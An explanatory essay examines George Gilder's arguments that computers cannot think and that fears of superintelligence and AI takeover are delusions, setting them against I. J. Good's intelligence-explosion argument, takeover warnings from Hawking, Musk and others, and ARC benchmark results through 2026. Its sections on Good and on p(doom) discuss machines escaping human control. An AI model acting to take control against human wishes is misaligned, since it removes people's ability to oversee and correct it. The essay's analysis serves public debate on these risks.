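# George Gilder's rejection of superintelligence, the singularity and fears of AI takeover

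## George Gilder and the warnings he rejects

George Gilder (born 1939) is an American investor and writer on economics and technology. He made his name with *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), a defence of supply-side economics that came out as Ronald Reagan took office and sold a million copies, according to Crisis Magazine's *Cloud Computing*. He then turned to forecasting technology. *Life After Television* (1990) predicted a computer "as portable as your watch" that would recognise speech and navigate streets, in a passage Peter Robinson read aloud when he interviewed Gilder for the Hoover Institution (2018). In 1991 Gilder and Bruce Chapman founded the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank that is the main promoter of intelligent design, the doctrine that a designer made living things and that evolution cannot account for them. Since 2018 Gilder has argued in books and many interviews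 that computers cannot think, and that predictions of machines outgrowing or overpowering humanity are therefore delusions.

In these predictions, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can do. Superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. The singularity is the predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and transforms history. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier used the word for technological change too fast for human affairs to continue as before. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, tied it to superhuman minds and argued that without them there would only be "a glut of technical riches".

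### Good's argument

Alan Turing was already saying in 1951, as Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records, that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, supplied a mechanism. It takes up one paragraph of a paper from 1965, and the original wording appears in Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The steps are these:

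1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

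Good defines his machine by what it can do, so his argument does not depend on whether it is conscious or understands anything the way a person does. Steps 2 and 3 follow almost trivially if the machine in step 1 exists, but Good's paragraph does not show that anyone can build it. Elsewhere in the paper he guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost. Step 4 also requires that each improvement not make the next so much harder that the process stalls, which Good took for granted.

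The docility condition is stranger than it looks. Good did not expect people to know how to control such a machine; the machine would have to tell them, and presumably only a machine that was already well disposed would do so. Barrat complains that writers who quote the paragraph nearly always drop this clause. Gilder does not. His short book *Gaming AI* (2020) gives the paragraph with the condition attached, according to Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Think They Can Create True Thinking Machines*, a summary on a website that the Discovery Institute runs. (The site is a reliable guide to what Gilder has said, and no independent authority on whether he is right.)

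Good changed his mind about whether to welcome the intelligence explosion. His 1965 paper opened with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In a biographical note written for an award in 1998, he said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Barrat found the note among papers that Good's assistant had kept. Good came to both views from the same argument, which suggests that the argument does not settle whether the explosion should be welcomed or feared.

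### Those who fear it and those who welcome it

The physicist Stephen Hawking made the best-known statement of the fear in December 2014, when he told the BBC that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race" (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). Like Good, he argued that such a system would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate. He added that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

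Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, makes the point with animals. Mind Matters quotes him as saying that when humans arrived, the next-cleverest primate fared badly and nearly all other species were subdued, "the lucky ones becoming pets, the unlucky… lunch". The comparison is effective because it doesn't require malice. People mostly bore the other apes no grudge, but still came to decide what happened to them.

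Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, has been warning about AI in public the longest. At MIT on 24 October 2014 he guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported. The headline of Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, quotes the same appearance. Musk repeated the warning to the National Governors Association in 2017, according to Chief Executive's *Tech Leaders Call AI and Automation a Threat to Human Life*. In October 2024 he told an investment conference in Riyadh that AI was "most likely going to be great", but that there was a 10% to 20% chance that it "goes bad". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) noted that he was raising billions for his own AI company at the time.

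In 2025 Elon Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that something smarter than all humans combined would arrive around 2029 or 2030, a remark that Reilly quoted in *The Spectator*. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (July 2026), he said he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and humans to have lost control in ten.

In Riyadh, Musk gave 10 to 20% as the chance that AI "goes bad", but Fong, in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*, gives it as the chance of AI "annihilating humanity". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that such estimates, which insiders call p(doom), sometimes refer to extinction and sometimes to the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The estimates also vary widely. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded the company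 AMI Labs, regards any figure as a wild guess and thinks doom much less likely than nuclear war. Others share Musk's worry. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%, and that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

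Ray Kurzweil welcomes the same prospect. An inventor who went to work at Google, he wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and is a friend of Gilder's. At the Discovery Institute's COSM conference in 2019, he predicted that people would merge with their computers by 2045, so in his version nobody is left behind. "Our intelligence will then be a combination of our biological and non-biological intelligence," he said, as quoted in Mind Matters' *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?*

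Hawking and Kurzweil disagree about whether we should want machines to surpass human intelligence, but they agree that it is possible. Gilder denies that it is. If he is right, the machine in Good's first step never arrives, so both Kurzweil's hope and Hawking's fear are unfounded and Gilder need not answer either in detail. But he seems to have no other answer to the warnings, since he does not argue that a superintelligent machine would be safe or that people could control it.

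This may be why he is so casual about who belongs in which camp. In interview after interview, he describes Musk flying off to a remote planet with Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, while everyone else retires to the beach on a guaranteed income. In the Hoover interview, he describes this scene and then, about half an hour later, says Musk paid for a conference on the dangers of AI, without remarking on the difference. In fairness to Gilder, Musk's own statements make the camps easy to confuse. Fortune (2026) wrote in August that Musk "has consistently painted a utopian picture of AI's future", and in the July interview with The Economist Musk forecast an "age of amazing abundance" alongside the loss of human control.

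### Gilder's statements, 2018 to 2026

The conference was a private meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, and Gilder gave it a chapter in *Life After Google* (2018). He wrote that the technologists had gathered to alert the world to a dire threat "posed by, well, by themselves". Mind Matters' *George Gilder* (2018) reprints an exchange with Forbes in which he was ruder, calling Asilomar "a kind of intellectual nervous breakdown" at which "all the Google people" declared their own creation the biggest danger to human survival. Gilder says that Musk essentially funded the event. His account of who was behind it is a little skewed, since the New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) identifies the organiser as the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that Tegmark co-founded.

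Gilder's mockery reflects a serious suspicion that warning about the terrible power of one's own product is a kind of boast. People still have this suspicion. Axios reported that many took Hubinger's 2026 estimate for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation. But a motive for making a claim is poor evidence that the claim is false, and neither Good nor Hawking had an AI company to sell.

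The other idea from 2018, "Google Marxism", has little to do with Marx's politics. Gilder told the broadcaster Mark Levin, in Mind Matters' *George Gilder explains what's wrong with "Google Marxism"*, that Marx's great error was to suppose that the factories and railways of the nineteenth century were the final human achievement in productivity, so that the only remaining problem was how to share out the wealth. Gilder argues that Google repeats this error with search engines, robotics and machine learning. He calls the supposed end point an "eschaton", a theological term for the last thing in history. Every generation of technologists has wrongly thought it had reached one.

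This is fair enough as an observation about hubris, but it falls short as a reply to Good, who gave a reason why this invention would differ from the others. Unlike a railway, a machine might be able to design better machines, and if it can, "last invention" follows. Gilder therefore has to reject an earlier step in the argument. He did so when Levin asked whether machines could leave humans far behind in this way, answering that they could not, because AI is a machine and machines are deterministic. At Hoover, Robinson asked whether machines would never be smart enough or whether it was impossible in principle, and Gilder said it was impossible in principle. Robinson also read him a warning from Henry Kissinger, who had been Gilder's tutor at Harvard. Gilder replied that Kissinger was a great man who had "absorbed the Google system of the world, and he is wrong". In an interview with The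 Wall Street Journal that year, summarised by Catholic University of America (2018), he called the whole genre of such warnings a "new catastrophe theory".

In *Gaming AI* (2020), Gilder argued more fully that computers cannot think. He discussed the book on 5 November of that year with Robert J. Marks, a computer engineer who directs the Discovery Institute's centre on AI, according to Mind Matters' *George Gilder on Superintelligent AI* (2020). Gilder restated Good's mechanism quite accurately, describing machines that design "ever-better machines" until they fill the universe with machine mind. He called the idea delusional, "a religion of the nerds" and an expression of what he calls the materialist superstition. Marks reminded him that he had called superintelligence "the rapture of the nerds", a phrase that likens the singularity to the Christian belief that the faithful will be swept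 up to heaven.

Both men thought the idea was losing support. Gilder saw "a certain moderation" in Kurzweil, and Marks had noticed less talk of AGI. Gilder expected an "Indian summer" for AI, a last good period before funding dried up again.

ChatGPT appeared two years later and did not change his mind. *ChatGPT unlikely to 'usurp human minds'* (Mzekandaba, 2023) reports that at a Huawei event in Barcelona in early 2023 he called it "just another phase in the evolution of the computer industry", and the idea that it usurps human minds "just preposterous". He did think it a great step forward and a valuable supplement to human minds, though incapable of real originality. That spring, in a Silicon Republic interview quoted in Mind Matters' *Gilder* (2023), he named a threat from AI that he does believe in, which is that people "worship it and defer to it".

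By the COSM conference on 19 November 2025, Gilder's enthusiasm had moved to hardware, specifically to processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. He was still optimistic about jobs. Mind Matters' *George Gilder* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI "will make people more productive and thus more employable". But he also said that AI was "going to produce all sorts of surprising outcomes", which is hard to square with his earlier remarks. In 2018 he had told Levin that a machine that surprises you is probably breaking down, and surprise was his test of human creativity. He probably meant that the surprises would come from people using AI, since he was speaking of the new opportunities it gives "us". That would reconcile the two remarks, though he now distinguished less sharply between the tool and its user.

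Gilder's most recent statement is a review of the economist Carl Benedikt Frey's *How Progress Ends*. In *Freedom and the Future*, Gilder (2026) begins by criticizing "fashionable prophesies of technological nirvana or artificial superintelligence". Frey contrasts those prophecies with data pointing to economic decline, and Gilder disputes much of Frey's economics. But he agrees that AI's promise depends on human intellect and does not make that intellect unnecessary.

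Over these eight years, Gilder's targets changed from Google to ChatGPT, and he added the danger of deference to the list. His central claim and its vocabulary hardly changed. In 2018, 2020, 2023 and 2025, he said that machines do not "usurp" human minds or human beings, and each time he then described AI as an extension or enhancement of the people who use it.

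## Why Gilder says a computer cannot think

Towards the end of *Gaming AI*, Gilder lists six assumptions that he thinks people make when they expect the singularity, and he rejects all of them:

- Modeling: a computer can deterministically model a brain.
- Big data: enough data will supply the answers.
- Binary reality: reliable links exist between a computer's symbols and the objects they stand for, or between "maps and territories".
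- Ergodicity: the same inputs always produce the same outputs.
- Locality: what people do reflects only the physical forces acting directly on them.
- Digital time: time is objective and advances in discrete steps, like the ticks of a computer's clock.

Mind Matters quotes the modeling assumption in "The Brain Is Not a Computer and Big Data Is Not a Big Answer". Binary reality and ergodicity appear in its *Maps Are Not Territories and Reality Needn't Follow Our Rules* (2020), and locality and digital time appear in its *Do Time and Space Mean the Same Thing to Humans* (2020).

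The list makes most sense as a description of the board game Go. A game of Go advances one move at a time, the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and nothing off the board matters. According to Gilder, AI researchers built a machine that could win at Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo, and then assumed that the rest of the universe worked the same way.

The list is less convincing as an account of what believers in superintelligence think. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion uses none of the six. Gilder also uses "ergodicity" in his own sense. Mathematicians call a process ergodic when its average over a long time equals its average over all its possible states. A series of coin tosses meets that definition, although nobody can predict the next toss. AI methods also do not generally depend on the same inputs always giving the same outputs. For example, a program that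 forecasts a 70% chance of rain allows for both rain and dry weather given the same inputs.

Reviewers mostly liked the book and wanted more of it. A review in the Independent Institute's journal, the *Independent Review*, called the arguments "generally sound" but complained that "the nail is rarely driven home". The reviewer noted that Gilder raises the quantum Zeno effect or Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in one sentence and drops it in the next. To a newcomer the result can feel like a "Gish Gallop", a debater's trick of making more points than anyone can answer. Mats Larsson, in Investing by the Books' *Gilder, George*, gave the book a grade of 4 in July 2021 and hoped that Gilder was right, but left open whether he was. Kadykalo (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Future of Human Jobs*, a review in a Ukrainian journal, highlighted Gilder's forecast that AI will do routine work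 under human control and help people with creative work. The complaint that Gilder doesn't finish his arguments is fair, but once the missing steps are filled in, several of them look less sound than the *Independent Review*'s reviewer thought.

### Signs and what they stand for

Gilder has the most to say about the binary reality assumption. His argument against it comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who held that a sign involves three things: the sign itself, the object it stands for, and an "interpretant" that connects them. Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Haven’t Created True Thinking Machines* illustrates this with a person who looks at a carton of eggs and thinks "12". The eggs are the object and "12" is the sign, which is distinct from the eggs. On Gilder's reading, the person is the interpretant, without whom the number has no connection to the eggs.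 He argues that a computer has only the signs, so a person still has to read its map of California, however detailed the map is.

Peirce used "interpretant" for the further sign that a sign creates in somebody's mind, not for the person, as the *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce* (1994) shows. In the egg carton example, the interpretant is the thought of a dozen eggs. Another of his definitions, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce’s Theory of Signs*, makes the interpretant an effect "upon a person". But Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Interpreter and Interpretant • Selection 2* (2024) records that Peirce called those words "a sop to Cerberus", a bribe to a guard dog, which he added because he despaired of making his "own broader conception understood". This suggests that he did not think an interpretant had to occur in a person. Gilder can still maintain that only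 a mind can connect signs to things, but he can't derive that claim from Peirce.

Gilder also draws on Go for this argument. In Mind Matters' *Why Is AI a Key Battleground in Philosophy and Religion?*, he tells Robert Marks that machines win at games because there "the symbols and the objects are the same". The point has some merit, because a program's internal Go board obeys exactly the rules of the real one, so the program can play itself millions of times and whatever it learns will hold in a real match. Nobody has such an exact copy of a motorway. Mind Matters illustrates the difference with a crash in which Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, probably mistook a truck for an overpass and tried to drive under it.

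But Gilder also uses Go to make a different point, which fits poorly with the first. In a passage of *Gaming AI* that Mind Matters quotes, he says that the stones are just small white and black stones until a player gives them meaning, and that without an interpretant "there is no winning or losing". Go would then have a gap between symbol and meaning, and AlphaGo won without an interpreter. If there is no gap, AlphaGo lacked nothing that the game requires. Gilder might answer that AlphaGo never knew it was playing a game, which is very likely true, but it still beat one of the best players in the world.

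The Independent Institute's reviewer stretches the idea to image classifiers, saying that for them also "the map is the territory", since they only turn pixels into labels. But a photograph of a dog is not the dog itself, and the label "dog" can be wrong about the animal in front of the camera. If the phrase applies here, it applies to any task at which a computer succeeds, so it no longer explains why computers succeed at some tasks and not others.

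A better account of how symbols connect to things starts with correction. Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup and stores the cup's position as a set of numbers. If the numbers are wrong, the hand misses, and the robot's program adjusts how it calculates positions from its camera. After enough misses, the numbers track the cup's position as it moves around the table, without anyone having to read them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 named the question of how symbols get their meaning the "symbol grounding problem", proposed a similar answer. He argued that a system has to be able to use its senses to pick out the things its symbols refer to.

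Gilder's own book contains an example. He admires AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes that proteins fold into. A predicted shape is clearly a map, and laboratories can test it by measuring the real molecule. AlphaFold does well on these tests. A defender of Gilder could say that human interpreters were involved throughout, because people chose the goal, supplied the training data and built the instruments. That is true, but they did this work beforehand, and nobody has to interpret each new protein to make the prediction correct.

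Mind Matters also cites the economist Gary Smith on the false patterns computers find when they search data with no idea what the patterns mean. Such searches have suggested that Google searches for "debt" predict stock prices, and that the amount of breakfast cereal a mother eats predicts her baby's sex. This is a real problem, though Smith blames human "seduction by patterns" for getting such nonsense into good journals. The usual way to expose a false pattern is to test it on new data. This is again correction by results, and a computer can do it too.

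None of this shows that the robot understands what a cup is, since it might track cups perfectly with no inner life. For Gilder, that is enough to conclude that it does not think. But such a machine might still outdo people, which is all that Good's definition requires.

### Gödel and Turing's oracle

At the Hoover Institution in 2018, Gilder explained the mistake of the researchers who met at Asilomar in three words: "They forgot Gödel." Kurt Gödel was the Austrian logician who announced his incompleteness theorem in 1930. The theorem concerns formal systems, meaning sets of axioms with fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. Suppose that a system has these properties:

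1. It is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its negation.
2. A mechanical procedure can list its axioms.
3. It can express a modest amount of arithmetic.

Then there is a statement in the system's language that the system can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel coded statements as numbers, so that a statement of arithmetic could also be about proofs. He built a statement G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, which would contradict G. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, and G is true because it states that it has no proof in the system.

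In Gilder's version of Gödel's theorem, "any logical system whatsoever" depends on propositions that it cannot prove. That is too broad, since some simpler systems, including a standard formulation of Euclid's geometry, are complete. Gilder also seems to confuse unprovable statements with axioms. Mathematicians have known since Euclid that a proof must start from unproved assumptions. Gödel discovered that some truths remain unprovable even after the axioms are in place.

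Gilder then turns to Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that computers have a related limit, the halting problem. Inference's *The Mind in Its Place* describes this limit: no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the machine will ever stop. Gilder concludes that Turing machines, the idealised computers in Turing's proof, depend on "oracles outside the machine to program them". In Larsson's summary of the book, every system needs an external programmer "that Turing called an oracle".

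The word "oracle" comes from Turing's 1939 paper *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, where he asks the reader to imagine some unspecified means of solving a class of problems that no computer can solve. He says nothing more about the oracle except that it cannot be a machine. Gilder might cite that remark, but Turing's reason for it is that a machine that solved those problems would contradict the 1936 result. Nothing in the definition makes the oracle a person, and the oracle does not write programs. A program consults it at certain steps and gets an answer back. Turing went on to show that a computer with an oracle still faces questions it can't answer. Elsewhere in the paper he discusses the part that intuition plays in a mathematician's reasoning, which may be why people confuse intuition with the oracle. The blog post *AI Evolves the Turing Machine* also describes the oracle as a human.

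Even if Gilder is right that every computer needs a programmer, that would not prevent an intelligence explosion, because in Good's account people build the first machine. It would prevent one only if no machine could program another, and neither Gödel nor Turing proved anything like that.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas published a related but more serious argument in 1961. He argued that a formal system cannot prove its own G, but we can see that G is true, so the human mind must be more than any formal system. The weakness is that we know G is true only if we know the system is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that basic arithmetic is consistent, but nobody could check the consistency of a system complicated enough to match everything a person can work out. The person might have the same kind of limit as the system.

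The limit might also apply to neither people nor computers in the way Gilder wants. In *Creationism on the Blockchain*, a review of *Life After Google*, David Gerard quotes the logician Torkel Franzén's point that human thought has no formally defined language, axioms or rules of inference, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. A learning program runs on fixed rules, but its guesses about the world are not theorems. It can guess wrongly, contradict itself and revise. Turing told an audience in 1947 that if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent. Gerard is openly contemptuous of Gilder's politics and religion, and some of the review is little more than abuse, but the mathematics supports him on Gödel. He adds that Gilder repeats the error in *Gaming AI*.

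The computer scientist William Rapaport (2022) argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is beyond computation, and that no such argument is as generally accepted as Turing's proof about the halting problem. Rapaport was writing the "yes" side of a planned debate book, and the lack of a proof that machines can't think doesn't prove that they can. But Gilder claims that machine thinking is impossible in principle, so he needs to prove it.

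### Surprise

Gilder's argument from creativity rests on Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded information theory in 1948. Shannon measured the information in an event by how improbable it was. If an event has probability p, its information in bits is

−log₂ p

A fair coin landing heads has probability 1/2 and so carries 1 bit of information. An event that was certain to happen carries 0 bits. Gilder reasons that a deterministic machine produces no information because everything it does was certain to happen, whereas "surprise is the essence of human creativity".

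The most famous move in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 is a good test of Gilder's view that a machine that surprises its owner is breaking down. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played at a point that hardly any professional would have considered. Its model of human play gave a person about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing that point. By Shannon's formula, the move carried −log₂(1/10,000), or about 13.3 bits, which makes it slightly more surprising than calling thirteen coin tosses correctly. AlphaGo won the game, so the surprise was not a breakdown.

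A machine that follows rules can still be surprising, because p depends on what the observer knows as well as on the move. The move carried 13.3 bits for someone expecting human play. Someone who had seen AlphaGo's calculations and thought the move 90% likely would have received only 0.15 bits, and someone with an exact copy of the program, including its random choices, could have run it first and received none. A deterministic process is unsurprising only to an observer who can work out the result in advance, and people use computers largely because they can't. Turing wrote from experience in 1950 that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency".

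Gilder answers that programmers fake creativity by adding random numbers, and that "randomness is minus information". This is nearly the opposite of Shannon's theory, in which a source of pure noise has the most information per symbol because its output is the hardest to predict. Noise does subtract information when it garbles a message on its way to a receiver, and Gilder may have had that in mind. But a Go program uses random numbers to pick things to try and then keeps what works, so no message is being garbled.

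Gilder presumably wants surprise that is also valuable. That is a sensible requirement for creativity, since the results of thirteen coin tosses are unpredictable but not creative. But Shannon explicitly left meaning out of his theory, so it can't be used to distinguish a brilliant move from a random one, let alone to show that only people make brilliant ones. Move 37 was both surprising and good, and AlphaGo played it because its calculations favoured it.

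Gilder cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin to support his claim that computers cannot be creative. The *Independent Review* complains that Gilder says Chaitin's "mathematics of creativity" exists but doesn't explain it. Gerard traced the phrase to Chaitin's *Proving Darwin* (2012). The book's model is an odd choice for Gilder, because it represents living things as computer programs that improve through random mutation. The model does use an oracle to remove mutations that would run for ever, but the oracle is again Turing's abstract device, not a human programmer. Marks says that human creativity is "non-algorithmic", which would prove Gilder's claim if it were true, but no one has shown that it is.

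### The brain's wiring and its power supply

Gilder also compares the human brain with the internet. In the podcast that Mind Matters transcribed in 2020, he told Marks that mapping all the connections in the global internet took about a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes), and that mapping those in one human brain would take about the same. So a single brain is about as densely connected as the whole internet, and it runs on 12 to 14 watts.

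The zettabyte is almost certainly the size of the set of images needed to map a brain's wiring. To trace the wiring, researchers cut brain tissue into extremely thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. A team from Harvard and Google did this with about one cubic millimetre of human cortex and got 1.4 petabytes of images (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes). A human brain is roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so photographing all of it in the same detail would produce about 1.7 zettabytes.

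A list of the brain's connections would be far smaller, since ten bytes are enough to record which two neurons a connection joins. The neuroscientist Yuri Danilov, whom Mind Matters quotes against the modeling assumption, estimates that the brain has 10¹² neurons with 10⁵ connections each. By his estimate, the list would take 10¹⁸ bytes, a thousandth of a zettabyte. Most estimates are much lower and would put the list at a few petabytes.

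The internet's zettabyte also measures data rather than connections. The *Independent Review* describes it as all the data on the internet in 2017, but Cisco, the network equipment company that popularised the phrase "zettabyte era", was counting the traffic that crossed the network in a year. Gilder has therefore compared photographs of a brain with data in transit, and it is a coincidence that both come to about a zettabyte.

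His argument from the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is stronger. The worm has about 300 neurons and 7,000 connections, which took ten years to map. Anthony Stretton, who had studied roundworm nerves for four decades, told Gilder that the map still does not explain how the worm's brain works, and that in many ways he "knew" more when he started. The *Independent Review* lists some of what a wiring diagram leaves out, such as the strength of each connection and the chemicals that change how neurons behave. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* adds that every neuron may in principle be unique, because each has its own mix of ion channels, the molecules that produce its electrical signals. According to the article, the only hope for simulation is that neurons fall into types.

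This is good evidence that copying a brain is very hard. It would count against superintelligence if copying a brain were the only way to build one, but AlphaGo was not a copy of a brain. The philosopher John Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, separates three questions that Gilder's modeling assumption treats as one: whether the brain is a digital computer, whether the mind is a program, and whether a computer can simulate what the brain does. The answers can differ. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2015), in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, answers yes to a version of the first question but concedes that many neuroscientists regard the comparison as another failed analogy, like Descartes's comparison of the brain to a hydraulic pump.

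Gilder's figure of 12 to 14 watts for the brain is slightly below the usual estimate of about 20, but his figures for the machines are much less accurate. He told the Hoover Institution that the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess was using "essentially gigawatts" from cloud data centres. That computer, IBM's Deep Blue, was a single machine, and it played in 1997, before cloud data centres existed. AlphaGo Zero, the version that beat AlphaGo by 100 games to none, ran on one machine with four specialised chips and probably drew about a kilowatt, a millionth of a gigawatt. Training it took far more energy, but Gilder's figure for the brain also excludes the energy used during a human player's years of training.

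Data centres have since grown to roughly match Gilder's figure. The research group Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, estimated that the largest one operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts for its computers. That would run about 73 million brains at 13 watts each. The comparison still somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because a data centre can handle many tasks at once and Kasparov was playing one game.

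Even a fair comparison would show only that machine thinking takes a lot of energy, not that it is impossible. Energy use does matter a good deal to forecasts. If a machine needed a power station to match one good engineer, few people would bother, and an intelligence explosion would be slow or would never start. The *Independent Review* raises a similar worry about the von Neumann bottleneck, the delay caused by keeping memory and processing apart in ordinary computers. But engineers can reduce both energy use and delays, and Gilder has spent recent years promoting wafer-sized processors designed to do so.

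## What AI has done since Gilder's 2020 book

Most of Gilder's argument is about what machines could ever do, which no single result can settle. But he has also made claims about existing AI, and anyone can check those against what has happened since.

In November 2020 Gilder thought AI was entering an "Indian summer" before another winter. In support, Mind Matters cited the software engineer Brendan Dixon's observation that roughly once a decade since the late 1960s, a promising wave of AI had run into real-world problems and lost its funding. Six years later the winter has not come. ARC Prize's *Results*, a page of scores on a reasoning test, has 38 entries from 14 companies for June to November 2026 alone, and funding continues for data centres the size of Colossus 2. Gilder gave no date, so a winter could still prove him right.

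He also told Robert Marks that "AI is application specific, essentially", meaning that each system works within one set of symbols on a job that people have defined. This describes AlphaGo well, since it could not have played draughts. But the general claim was already doubtful, because GPT-3, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, could translate, write verse and do a little arithmetic, though often badly. By July 2026 a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Gilder added that all computers are application specific. That is true if responding to any request counts as one application, but then the claim places no limit on what AI can do.

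He was more accurate in 2023, when he told Vish Gain of Silicon Republic that ChatGPT was "a consensus engine" and "not fundamentally creative". A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of human writing, so its default answer does tend to be typical. Whether AI can go beyond typical answers is a separate question, and Gilder has since cited a test designed to measure something close to that ability.

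### The ARC test

François Chollet, a software engineer, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up a new skill, rather than how many skills it already has. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule has turned the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed space. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help. People need about 30 seconds per task, and two who tried the private test set scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

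In his summer 2026 review of Carl Benedikt Frey's book, Gilder repeats Frey's point that language models grew ten-thousandfold between 2019 and 2024 while their ARC scores stayed close to zero. He adds that "GPT-4.0" scored around 5%. He presumably means GPT-4o, since that model scored 5% and the original GPT-4 scored near zero.

The figures are right but outdated. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice tasks, and the higher score cost thousands of dollars per task, against about $5 for a person. Even so, the result had made the statistic obsolete about a year and a half before Gilder's review appeared.

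Part of Frey's point still holds. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the test, wrote that nobody could have got o3's results by giving GPT-4 more computing power. o3 did better because it worked through a problem before answering, apparently by searching among many possible lines of reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that language models without this step still did poorly on the original test. So Gilder was right that scale alone was not enough, but he presents the failure of one method as a limit on machines. Even in 2020, a program that searched through combinations of hand-written rules had scored about 20% on that test.

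The foundation has twice made the test harder. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but requires several steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per task. ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model had reached 37.6% by December 2025. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and how to win, and the score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. In the spring the leading models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

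| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7% to 87.5% | – | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | – |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7%, or 99.9% with adapter |
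| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3%, or 100% with adapter |

In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The "adapter" also lets it keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI had complained in July about the effect of losing that reasoning. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels when it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. The standard set-up is useful for comparing different companies' models, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads there with 81.2%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players also remember their earlier thinking. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human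 tester on 96% of levels.

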